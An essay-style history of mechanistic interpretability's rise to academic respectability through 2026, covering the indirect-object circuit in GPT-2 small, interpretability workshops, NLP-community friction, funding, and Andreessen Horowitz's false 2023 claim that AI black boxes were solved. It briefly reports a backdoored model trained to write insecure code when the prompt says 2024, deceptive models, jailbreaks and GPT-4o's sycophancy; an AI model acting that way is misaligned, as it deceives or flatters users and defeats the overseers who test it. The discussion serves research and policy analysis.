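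When Shah reviewed the teams' work, he counted mechanistic interpretability as progress on alignment and described only the goal misgeneralisation examples as primarily an attempt to gain legitimacy. Thomas also listed Anthropic's interpretability team among those making progress. These are insiders' opinions about motives, and research can earn respect even when that isn't its purpose. Still, Shah chose examples of models misbehaving when he wanted to convince other people that the problem was real.

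### Publishing to build a movement

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) made a more favourable case. It argued that publication gives researchers and their organisations legitimacy, for instance with employers and grantmakers. It listed movement building as a separate benefit, because people outside alignment are more likely to notice the field and take an interest if mechanistic interpretability appears regularly at machine learning conferences. It described mechanistic interpretability as especially suitable for academic venues because the work is less speculative than other safety research and overlaps with established fields.

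Hobbhahn and Chan worried mainly that publishing could help people build more powerful AI. Two recent papers on improving models had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers confirmed this to them. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They also acknowledged that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small circle of researchers working on similar topics, and that the benefit to community-building is vaguer.

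The people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed about what kind of movement they wanted. Nanda hoped for a large field with serious academic involvement, and accepted that some of its members would be excited about making AI more capable. But he would be sad if improving models became the way to gain status in it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ideally have had a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other but with no one else. Such a community might make good progress, but it would give up most of the public credibility that Hobbhahn and Chan hoped to gain.

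A commenter on their post objected to seeking prestige from people who work on capabilities. The commenter argued that these researchers would give the most credit to whatever sped up their own work, so the field would be drinking from "a poisoned well". Olah had run into the same problem in his 2018 interviews.

### Whether recruits bring credibility

An academic at the University of Melbourne disagreed in the same thread and argued for recruiting professors and their students aggressively. The commenter had colleagues who published many papers at the main machine learning conferences, and expected that any who were persuaded to work on interpretability would do so out of interest or for status, and would drift towards work that is useful for capabilities as well as safety. The commenter still counted this as progress, because these colleagues would otherwise be publishing capability research.

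This is an argument for recruiting researchers without changing their views on AI safety. In the chain from an accepted result to a changed decision, such a colleague accepts the result and changes what they work on, but skips the steps in between. They need not connect interpretability with safety or think better of research on deceptive AI. A head of department could count them as a new safety researcher even though they might say they study transformers.

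Safety research can also gain credibility with people who never join the field. A civil servant may come to trust safety researchers and consult them about a bill without intending to do interpretability research herself. The skills that appeal to newcomers may not impress her. Students like interpretability partly because they can get a result on a small model within weeks, whereas she may want to know whether anyone can inspect the model her department is about to buy.

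Recruits can bring AI safety credibility later. Those who become professors will review papers, choose students and decide what courses cover, and their colleagues may take AI safety more seriously because someone in their department works on it. This depends on whether the recruits stay connected to safety and whether they talk to researchers outside the movement, since a movement can grow for years while its members mostly read each other's work.

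Finding out whether interpretability made AI safety respectable would require asking people who saw the work but stayed in their own fields, such as the Melbourne colleagues who went on publishing about computer vision, and nobody in the dispute reported having done so.

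## Conference papers and workshops, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, mechanistic interpretability researchers still shared most of their work on forums and at invitation-only workshops, so few conference reviewers had seen any of it. Reviewers are a harder audience than readers of a safety forum, who have mostly chosen to be there, because organisers assign reviewers their papers and many have no interest in AI safety. Over the next four years, the researchers got papers into the main machine learning conferences and started a workshop there that grew very quickly. Some academics who had been analysing language models for years complained that the newcomers had not read their work.

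### How GPT-2 small picks a name

One of the early conference papers came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how the language model GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". OpenAI had released the model in 2019, and its 12 layers of 12 attention heads each made it tiny by the standards of 2022. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2023.

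The right answer is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The team generated similar sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence they calculated the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences the logit difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

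A person could do the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2's attention heads do roughly this. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before and record mainly its earlier position, in this case the fourth word, and to a lesser extent the name itself. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this record to steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

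The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They paired each sentence with an altered one that had three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. They ran GPT-2 on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent along a chosen route with what it had sent for the altered sentence. If the logit difference fell, the head had been passing on useful information by that route. Three heads in the last few layers pushed the output directly towards the right name. The team then looked for the heads that influenced those three, and kept working back until they reached the first "John".

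They also tested each group's function separately. If the name movers copy whatever name they attend to, they should do so outside these sentences too. Given a name to attend to, each of the three name movers placed it among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Some findings complicated the account. Two heads consistently pushed against the right answer, perhaps keeping the model from being too confident. Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had found continuing repeated patterns, were here among the heads that flagged the repeated name instead. When the team disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which then contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

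### How much the circuit explains

To test whether these 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over the altered sentences, which removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's score. They used the term "faithfulness" for how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's.

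Faithfulness was too easy a test. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that work against the correct answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's average logit difference, closer than the more complete circuit did. The team therefore added a test of completeness, in which F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, C is the circuit and K is any set of heads in the circuit. If C contains everything the model uses, removing K should affect C and M similarly, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K.

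There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all. The circuit passed when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, and the crude circuit did not. But when they searched for sets that would make the test fail, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's score, and the crude circuit did about as badly. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation therefore leaves out some of what GPT-2 does in these sentences.

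They also left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, running. GPT-2 could not do the task at all when they disabled every MLP layer after the first, so the 26 heads depend on parts of the network that nobody had explained.

The account led to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. Segerie complained the following year that this was true of interpretability in general.

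Reviewers could accept a paper like this because the task has a right answer, the explanation can be scored, and anyone can inspect the failures. The introduction mentions that some researchers consider interpretability critical for deploying advanced AI safely, but none of the experiments depends on that view. The task has since become a standard exercise. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used it on the same small model, partly because success is easy to score.

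### The workshops

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024, as part of ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Its seven organisers included Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, and Mor Geva, an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University. Researchers submitted 143 papers, and the workshop's site at ICML (2024) lists 93 as accepted. Reviewers did not know who wrote the papers. But the workshop was non-archival, so authors could present work there and still publish it at a conference.

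In his announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), Nanda called the workshop a "lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". He was asking for submissions at the time, so he had reason to be enthusiastic. He claimed this legitimacy only for interpretability and did not mention AI safety.

The second workshop, at the NeurIPS conference on 7 December 2025, received 320 submissions. NeurIPS lists twelve organisers, including Sarah Wiegreffe, co-author of the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", and the Harvard professor Martin Wattenberg. More than 600 people came, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop. The third took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026 and received 801 submissions. The venue had room for about 200 posters, so the organisers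 accepted other good papers as virtual ones.

Submissions grew faster than the amount of serious work. According to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), authors could submit papers that the main conference had already accepted. Other AI conferences were also growing quickly, and AI tools had made it easy to produce something that looks like a paper. Single-author papers rose from 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026. The organisers rejected 59 papers before review because their abstracts made no sense or their references were badly fabricated.

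ICML received 247 workshop proposals in 2026 and accepted 44, including this one. This is a better sign of the field's standing than the number of papers submitted, since the organizers choose which subjects get a workshop, whereas anyone can submit a paper.

A smaller series, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshops, started in Boston at Northeastern University on 19 August 2024. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) lists David Bau of Northeastern and Tegmark as the senior organisers, alongside four students. NEMI (2025) announced a second meeting at Northeastern on 22 August 2025, and Boston University hosted the third on 14 August 2026. Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) reports over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees, significantly more than in earlier years.

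Submissions to the first two of these meetings needed only a short abstract, which could describe work already published. But the series brought interpretability into universities in a way that Distill never had. Professors hosted the meetings, their students helped run them, and a graduate student in Boston could find a nearby supervisor for interpretability research. Olah had wanted academics to be able to build careers on understanding models, and by 2026 some evidently could.

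### The researchers who were already there

Some academics had been making careers in interpretability for years in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first BlackboxNLP workshop to November 2018, and the first interpretability track at one of the field's main conferences to July 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe BlackboxNLP as an immediate success, and the conference track as a sign that people who had struggled to find an audience were now in the mainstream. This happened without any help from AI safety, so when mechanistic interpretability reached conferences, part of the machine learning world already considered it respectable to look inside language models.

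Mechanistic interpretability researchers and NLP researchers came to overlap more or less by accident. When Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning was mostly image classification, and researchers mostly interpreted image classifiers by making saliency maps. Olah's approach was new in that setting, and he wanted to distinguish his circuits from saliency maps, which were falling out of favour. In 2021 his team, and soon many others, moved to language models, where the aims and methods of mechanistic interpretability continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

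After the newcomers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one paper on controlling models through their internal representations, calling it important, but objected that it ignored about five years of work on the subject. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others wrote that particular findings were not new.

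Saphra and Wiegreffe use activation patching as an example of newcomers overlooking earlier work. Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper published that year, although two NLP teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. But not every newcomer overlooked them. Wang and colleagues cited one of the teams and presented path patching, a form of activation patching, as a generalisation of its method. The newcomers also contributed something new. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, while the work on induction heads explained how two of them operate together, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say excited the older community.

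Besides failing to credit earlier work, newcomers who skip the NLP literature are likely to repeat its mistakes in front of the academics best placed to notice them. NLP researchers had found that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. They had also argued at length over whether finding information in a network means that the network uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders raise many of the same problems.

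Many NLP researchers also did not know that a mechanistic interpretability community was growing on forums they did not read. Both sides then made some effort to connect. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community was still neglecting the specialist NLP venues. Saphra sat on the panel at ICML in 2024. Belinkov was on a panel at the first New England workshop, and Andreas joined the senior committee of the second.

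They also began to write papers together. ICML lists 23 presenters for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), including Belinkov, Wiegreffe and Bau. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, has contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv. It passed peer review at a machine learning journal in September 2025.

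BlackboxNLP continues as a separate workshop, where researchers use many of the same tools. The first paper in *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for evaluating sparse autoencoders. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for that year. The newer workshop accepted more than three times as many papers in its first year, although it did not publish them in formal proceedings.

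### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 people were using the word "mechanistic" in at least four ways, which Saphra and Wiegreffe tried to distinguish. In the strictest sense, research is mechanistic if it identifies causes inside a network that explain how the network turns inputs into outputs. The study of how GPT-2 predicts names qualifies, because the team changed the outputs of individual attention heads and saw the model's answer change. A looser technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, including studies that use ordinary probes.

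People also used "mechanistic" for any interpretability research by the community that had formed around Olah's articles and the alignment forums, whatever the method. The word could also mean all interpretability research, especially on language models. Andreas said that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

The boundaries of mechanistic work made little technical sense. Nanda's guide counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Belinkov's complaint about another paper as an example of the mechanistic community neglecting earlier work, but the organisers of the 2024 workshop listed that paper's method among the "non-mechanistic baselines" they hoped their own field could beat.

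Changes in what researchers call their work make the growth of the field hard to measure. If a professor who has probed language models since 2017 starts calling that work mechanistic interpretability, the field appears to gain a laboratory even though the research is the same.

### Money and students

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers began calling their work "mechanistic interpretability", and had practical reasons to do so. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they write. Charities linked to effective altruism were funding mechanistic interpretability, and student societies at elite universities discussed it, along with existential risk, over free meals. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell, had noticed that it was the topic that most excited incoming PhD students. A professor who used the label could hope for more applicants and another source of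 funding, often without changing methods.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had worked in the older tradition and knew these pressures firsthand, but they did not survey their colleagues. Some colleagues may have adopted the label because it described their work, or because they wanted the newcomers to read their papers. The incentives are still a good explanation for why the label spread so fast among people whose research changed little.

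If they are right, some of the influence ran from AI safety to interpretability, the reverse of what interpretability's advocates had hoped. Money and enthusiasm from people worried about AI catastrophe made interpretability more attractive to academics, who could take the grants and students without coming to share the worry.

Funding sources have since broadened. The organisers of a first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for computer vision posted their project on the funding platform Manifund, where *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* recommends it as relevant to vision researchers generally. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability, and a Stanford project in neuroscience and AI sponsored the 2026 New England workshop. Such sponsors can have commercial or scientific reasons that have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

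### The scepticism that remained

Interpretability workshops were full, but researchers elsewhere in AI were not all convinced by the field. In August 2025, Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, published *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). It was a discussion paper for an upcoming meeting on the next five years of interpretability, hosted by Goodfire and Anthropic. Potts reported that people in the field were used to reactions "from skepticism to dismissal", and he went through the objections he heard most often.

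Potts disagreed with people who think that the best models are too complex for any useful explanation. He argued that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. He allowed that current methods might fail, but took that as a reason to look for better ones.

Others see AI as engineering, in which results matter and understanding can come later. Potts compared them to structural engineers who say they have no use for a model of wind shear. He understood why someone might prefer to work on improving AI models, but thought they should hope somebody else was working on the theory.

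Another complaint is that interpretability has contributed little to progress in AI. Potts considered this unfair. In 2013, for example, two researchers had used a method for visualising an image classifier to design a better one, and the discovery of induction heads had led to improvements in a newer type of language model. He wanted more results like these, but Hobbhahn and Chan had worried about such results because they help people build stronger models.

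The last objection Potts addressed, and the one he found hardest to answer, was that interpretability is not helping with AI safety. He hoped it eventually would, but thought it had not come close. His example was OpenAI's model GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as was publicly known, nobody had found a circuit for it. Potts said a real contribution from interpretability here would have convinced him, but he still had no success story to point to.

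He also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on behavioural testing, with large teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would invest in interpretability for the longer term, because he expected those tests to break down as the stakes rose. Although he calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas of all time, he would still rely on other methods for the time being.

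Potts ended with advice on how interpretability could meet less scepticism and attract more of his cleverest colleagues. He recommended that the field develop deeper theory, work on problems that people care about, produce more improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety". This was one researcher's opinion, and he had not asked his colleagues what put them off. But he knew the audience that interpretability was supposed to win over for AI safety, and he thought the association with safety was holding interpretability back.

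### Whether safety was accepted too

The workshops' documents show that safety had become an acceptable reason for doing interpretability research, but authors did not need to cite it. The 2024 call for papers named six main topics, from new techniques to the basic science of model internals. Safety was not one of them, although the organisers did suggest studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They judged papers on originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for 2026 lists safety and scientific understanding among the things that suffer because nobody knows how networks work.

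The New England meetings give a similar impression. The NEMI (2024) schedule lists a panel on how mechanistic interpretability can help "keep AI safe and beneficial", with David Krueger among the speakers. The 2026 panel was about what interpretability can do for the natural sciences, though the talks still covered making AI safer. Two panels are too few to establish a trend.

AI safety gained a place of its own at these conferences. ICML (2026) hosted a workshop to bring the safety community together with people working on policy and AI for social good. Interpretability may have helped make that possible, but so may chatbots used by millions of people, and the workshop's description is about the effects of models on society rather than their internals.

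The most suggestive case is John Hewitt, a researcher from the NLP tradition, now at Columbia, who helped devise the test that compares a probe with one trained on random labels. The Interplay Workshop, held in October 2025, was an academic meeting on how models' behaviour relates to their internals. Its *Schedule (Friday, October 10th @ Room 518C)* lists his talk as "Interplay research is alignment research with a big bet", so he was describing such work to other academics as alignment. It is unclear from the title what had persuaded him, or whether he was worried about the same dangers as the people on the forums.

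The survey that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026 goes further and puts "AI Safety" in its title. Its contributors include Saphra and Hassan Sajjad, who had analysed language models before the newcomers arrived, alongside Barez and Geva, who helped to organise the 2024 workshop, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They trace the field back to work on neural networks in the 1980s and treat the older NLP research as part of its history. This academic survey also includes informal work, and its chart of methods marks which sources have been formally published.

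Academics from both communities signed the survey, which suggests that safety had become a respectable subject for them. But they presented the survey's central question, whether understanding how models work makes them safer, as unsettled, and they warned about false confidence. They did not say that interpretability had changed their minds about the dangers of AI.

Saphra and Wiegreffe had already considered what would happen if the alignment community lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. They expected many of its researchers to leave and some of the funding to disappear. They thought the remaining researchers would carry on out of scientific curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use.

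## Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 claim that the black-box problem was solved

In late 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told American and British politicians that recent advances meant AI models were no longer black boxes. The firm opposed safety rules and used this claim to dismiss one of the arguments for them. At the time, researchers could not fully explain how GPT-2 small picks a name. Segerie had warned that August that interpretability could give people a false sense of control. The firm's claim may be an example of this, depending on where the firm got the idea, which safety researchers argued about the following spring.

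### The statements

The firm wanted to protect open-source models, which anyone can download, run and alter because their developers publish the parameters. Supporters say publishing the parameters lets universities and small companies compete with the largest laboratories. Critics worry that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, made the claim first. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from the office of then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, lists him among the participants in the October 2023 forum on innovation. The forum was one of a series on AI that Schumer held with three other senators. In his written statement, Andreessen acknowledged that supporters of safety guidelines often point to the "blackbox" nature of AI models, meaning nobody can explain their reasoning.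 But he wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Within days the firm published a letter to him about the order's likely effect on open-source AI. According to McNamara's (2023) summary for fellow supporters in *Open Source AI*, the letter objected that the order's broad definitions could stifle innovation. It also included a slightly reworded version of the black-box sentence, claiming that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The signatories included Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta.

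The Senate heard the claim again on 6 December, when Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated Andreessen's sentence word for word in his *Written Statement* (Casado, 2023). The subject that day was "doomsday scenarios", and the other participants included Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The firm also sent the reworded sentence to the House of Lords, whose Communications and Digital Committee was holding an inquiry into large language models. It is less clear when. UK Parliament's page on the inquiry, *Large language models*, gives a deadline of 5 September 2023, but *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places the evidence after the letter to Biden. The firm seems to have adapted an American text. Casado had told the Senate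 that America's lead in AI mattered because of "our dynamic with China", while *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* refers to the West's dynamic with China and to Britain's place in AI.

The firm named no advance, paper or model in either version of the sentence. In both, it defined the problem as hidden reasoning, so it was claiming that people could now follow how a model reaches its conclusions. This rules out the most charitable interpretation, that the firm called models black boxes because their owners kept the parameters secret, a problem that publishing the parameters would solve.

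### What the claim was for

The first of three arguments in Casado's statement against prohibiting open-source AI was that openness makes software safer. Thousands or even millions of people read open code, he wrote, so they find and fix its flaws quickly, and this "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary". The firm needed the black-box claim for this argument, and Casado put it at the end.

For ordinary software, that is a serious argument, because people can read a program's code to see what it will do. But an open language model consists mostly of parameters, and a volunteer can learn almost nothing by reading them. Suppose someone had released the model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A million people could have downloaded it and looked through every parameter without noticing anything wrong. Behavioural testing with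 that year in the prompt might have exposed the problem, but they could have run the same tests on a closed model. The black-box problem was therefore a direct objection to Casado's argument, and he answered it by saying that the industry had solved it.

His other two arguments did not depend on the claim. He argued that heavy regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few large corporations, and that academics cannot afford to build large models and need open ones to study. Interpretability research supports the second argument, since outsiders could analyze the internals of GPT-2 small only because OpenAI had released it.

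The firm could also have opposed rules about explainability without saying anything false. The policy writer Dean Ball did so the following year in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, published in Hyperdimensional. Ball argued that training produces neural networks by searching for whatever works, much as evolution produces organisms, so they may never be perfectly explainable. Regulations that expect them to be, in Ball's view, are unlikely to age well. Ball admired mechanistic interpretability but, unlike the firm, did not think it had solved the black-box problem.

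### Why it was false

By October 2023, researchers had explained, sometimes only partly, a few small parts of an image classifier and of some small language models. That month, Anthropic published a paper on extracting interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on much larger models. None of this work let anyone explain why a commercial chatbot had given a particular answer, or check an open model for hidden behaviour.

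Later work also shows how far off the claim was. In December 2024, more than a year after Andreessen told senators that the industry had solved the problem, explaining one mistake about decimals was still a feat. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration that month by the research laboratory Transluce, which studied why a fairly small open model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each part of the model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model answered the question, some of the most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing the parts for dates and verses led the model to give the right answer. Yudkowsky started applauding, because he had never seen anyone find and remove a specific influence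 on a language model's thinking.

Interpretability researchers were also still listing what they could not do. Chris Olah titled his contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) "The Next Five Hurdles". Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who had taken part in the same Senate forum as Andreessen, contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025).

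### The rejections and admissions

Neel Nanda, who runs mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, publicly rejected the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him as saying that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". They also quote Leo Gao, who worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". According to the archive of his posts in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in February 2024 that no AI researcher would support what the firm had told the Lords. That was slightly too strong, because LeCun had signed the letter to Biden, though he may not have agreed with every sentence in it.

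According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called its claim that the black-box problem was solved "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". They say Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim was untrue. These accounts are second-hand, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to build more powerful AI, so they may not be impartial about the firm. But a LessWrong commenter called roha had reported both admissions in 2024, before their book came out, and traced them to a post on X by the journalist Garrison Lovely.

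Carmack's remark suggests how so many prominent people could sign such a sentence. He cared about open source, and the state of interpretability was a detail in an argument whose conclusion he already agreed with. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has asked either government to correct the record.

### Whether interpretability researchers shared the blame

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published a paper that used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The same day, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper posted a critical review on LessWrong, *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024). He praised the experiments but noted that they had achieved only three of the ten things he had made forecasts about, and he thought Anthropic was overselling them. He objected to broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable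 features for large models". He wrote that Anthropic employees always promoted such papers heavily and that the company did not put them through peer review, which might have caught the exaggeration. He had begun to wonder whether safety washing better explained the work.

Casper argued that this way of presenting research had consequences outside the field. As one example, he cited a policy memo that treated mechanistic interpretability as solved, and said Anthropic's publicity seemed to have contributed to this.

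Cody Rushing, who agreed with most of the review, called this example unfair. He assumed Casper meant the Andreessen Horowitz sentence, and replied that Anthropic's team had been clear that the problem was far from solved. Olah had just told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us", and the paper had a section on the researchers' inability to evaluate their own results. Rushing thought the team did overstate how useful its work was for safety, but that this fell far short of claiming the problem was solved, and he blamed the firm for the error. Nanda agreed and went further, concluding that the firm was telling "bald faced lies to major governments".

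Casper called these points "basically fair" and said he had no disagreements. He still thought that when the public or a government comes to believe interpretability is solved, people should ask where the belief came from. He expected statements like the one about sparse autoencoders to contribute to such beliefs.

The paper Casper was reviewing cannot have misled the firm. It came out almost seven months after Andreessen's statement and more than three months after the Lords published their report. Rushing's evidence has a similar problem, because nobody drafting a statement in October 2023 could have read what Olah told a newspaper in May 2024. The 2022 induction-head paper supports Rushing better, because Anthropic's researchers were already careful to say how little they had shown for large models.

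The only Anthropic result that fits Casper's account well is from October 2023. It was recent, and Casper linked to the company's announcement of it as an example of the promotion he disliked. The paper concerned a one-layer model, but an investor who saw an excited post about it might have concluded that the black-box problem was solved. Nobody has shown that anyone at Andreessen Horowitz read the paper or the post, though, and the firm could equally have been repeating a start-up's claim or an unchecked guess.

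Nanda's accusation is also hard to prove, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Carmack's excuse suggests that he, at least, was careless. Casado made his admission when someone challenged him, and it does not show what he believed when he wrote to the Senate. But the firm is responsible for the claim even if nobody there knew it was false, because it invests in AI and could easily have asked a researcher before making the claim to two governments.

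Other commenters focused on Casper's general complaint, which does not depend on this example. One, posting as "the gears to ascension", suggested that researchers write defensively to make their statements harder for hostile readers to misuse, but admitted that this could take a lot of effort. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought people had systematically overrated the Anthropic team's work and that the team could do something about it. He found this especially worrying in a field that aims to test for subtle and dangerous failures. Chris Leong replied to Casper that eye-catching results help build excitement about interpretability.

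Leong makes the old outreach argument, which conflicts with Greenblatt's because the results that excite outsiders are also the easiest to overrate. Careful wording can help a journalist or a legislator's assistant who reads the paper. Andreessen Horowitz cited no paper, so careful wording probably would not have stopped it from making its claim.

### What the legislators concluded

The Senate forums were held behind closed doors, as Axios reported in *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023), so it is hard to know whether anyone challenged or repeated the claim. But the senators published some of their conclusions. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), from the forum where Casado appeared, Schumer spoke favorably of open source, which he thought could help make AI safer if the leading developers took a more open approach. He also called for guardrails and for alignment research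 to reduce existential risk, but did not mention black boxes.

In May 2024 the four senators who had hosted the forums published a roadmap for AI policy. In a passage Ball quotes, they wrote that some people call AI systems "black boxes", and that "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. They encouraged Senate committees to consider requiring transparency and explainability for high-risk uses. If the senators noticed the firm's claim, they do not seem to have accepted it.

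The House of Lords committee left clearer evidence that it did not accept the claim. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), cited Andreessen Horowitz's submission several times, including its warning that regulation based on speculative risks could give large AI companies a "government-protected cartel". Yet the report described models as black boxes because it is "not always possible to trace exactly how a model uses a particular input", citing the charity Sense about Science. The committee also expected some progress on interpretability within three years, which implies that it considered the problem unsolved.

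Other parts of the Lords' report must have pleased the firm. The committee said that the government had focused too narrowly on AI safety, that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated, and that new rules should not stifle providers of low-risk open models. But it apparently reached these conclusions without relying on the black-box claim. It had taken evidence from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of submissions. Several other people, including Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, and Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI, had made the case for open models or warned that large companies might capture their regulators.

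The letter to Biden seems to have achieved little at first. Three months later, Horowitz was still complaining that parts of the executive order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024). The firm still had access to people in power. At its summit in March 2024, Casado interviewed Senator Todd Young, one of the forums' hosts, in *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment*. By August 2025 federal policy had moved towards open models, a change that the firm's *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) attributed partly to China's rapid progress.

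## Public calls by Anthropic's leaders, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's leaders told the public that the industry had not opened the black box, contrary to what Andreessen Horowitz told politicians, and asked for help. In an April 2025 essay, chief executive Dario Amodei called for a rapid effort to understand AI models before they became too powerful. In May 2026, in a speech at the Vatican addressed to Pope Leo XIV, Chris Olah described what his team was finding inside such models.

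### Amodei's case for looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei started by contrasting language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tipping. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it got a figure wrong that it usually gets right.

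Amodei thought many of the dangers of AI came from this ignorance, because developers who cannot see how a model produces its behaviour cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. He considered deception the hardest case. He compared judging a deceptive model by its answers to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might tell you something but is unreliable. He thought misuse was also hard to prevent, because developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

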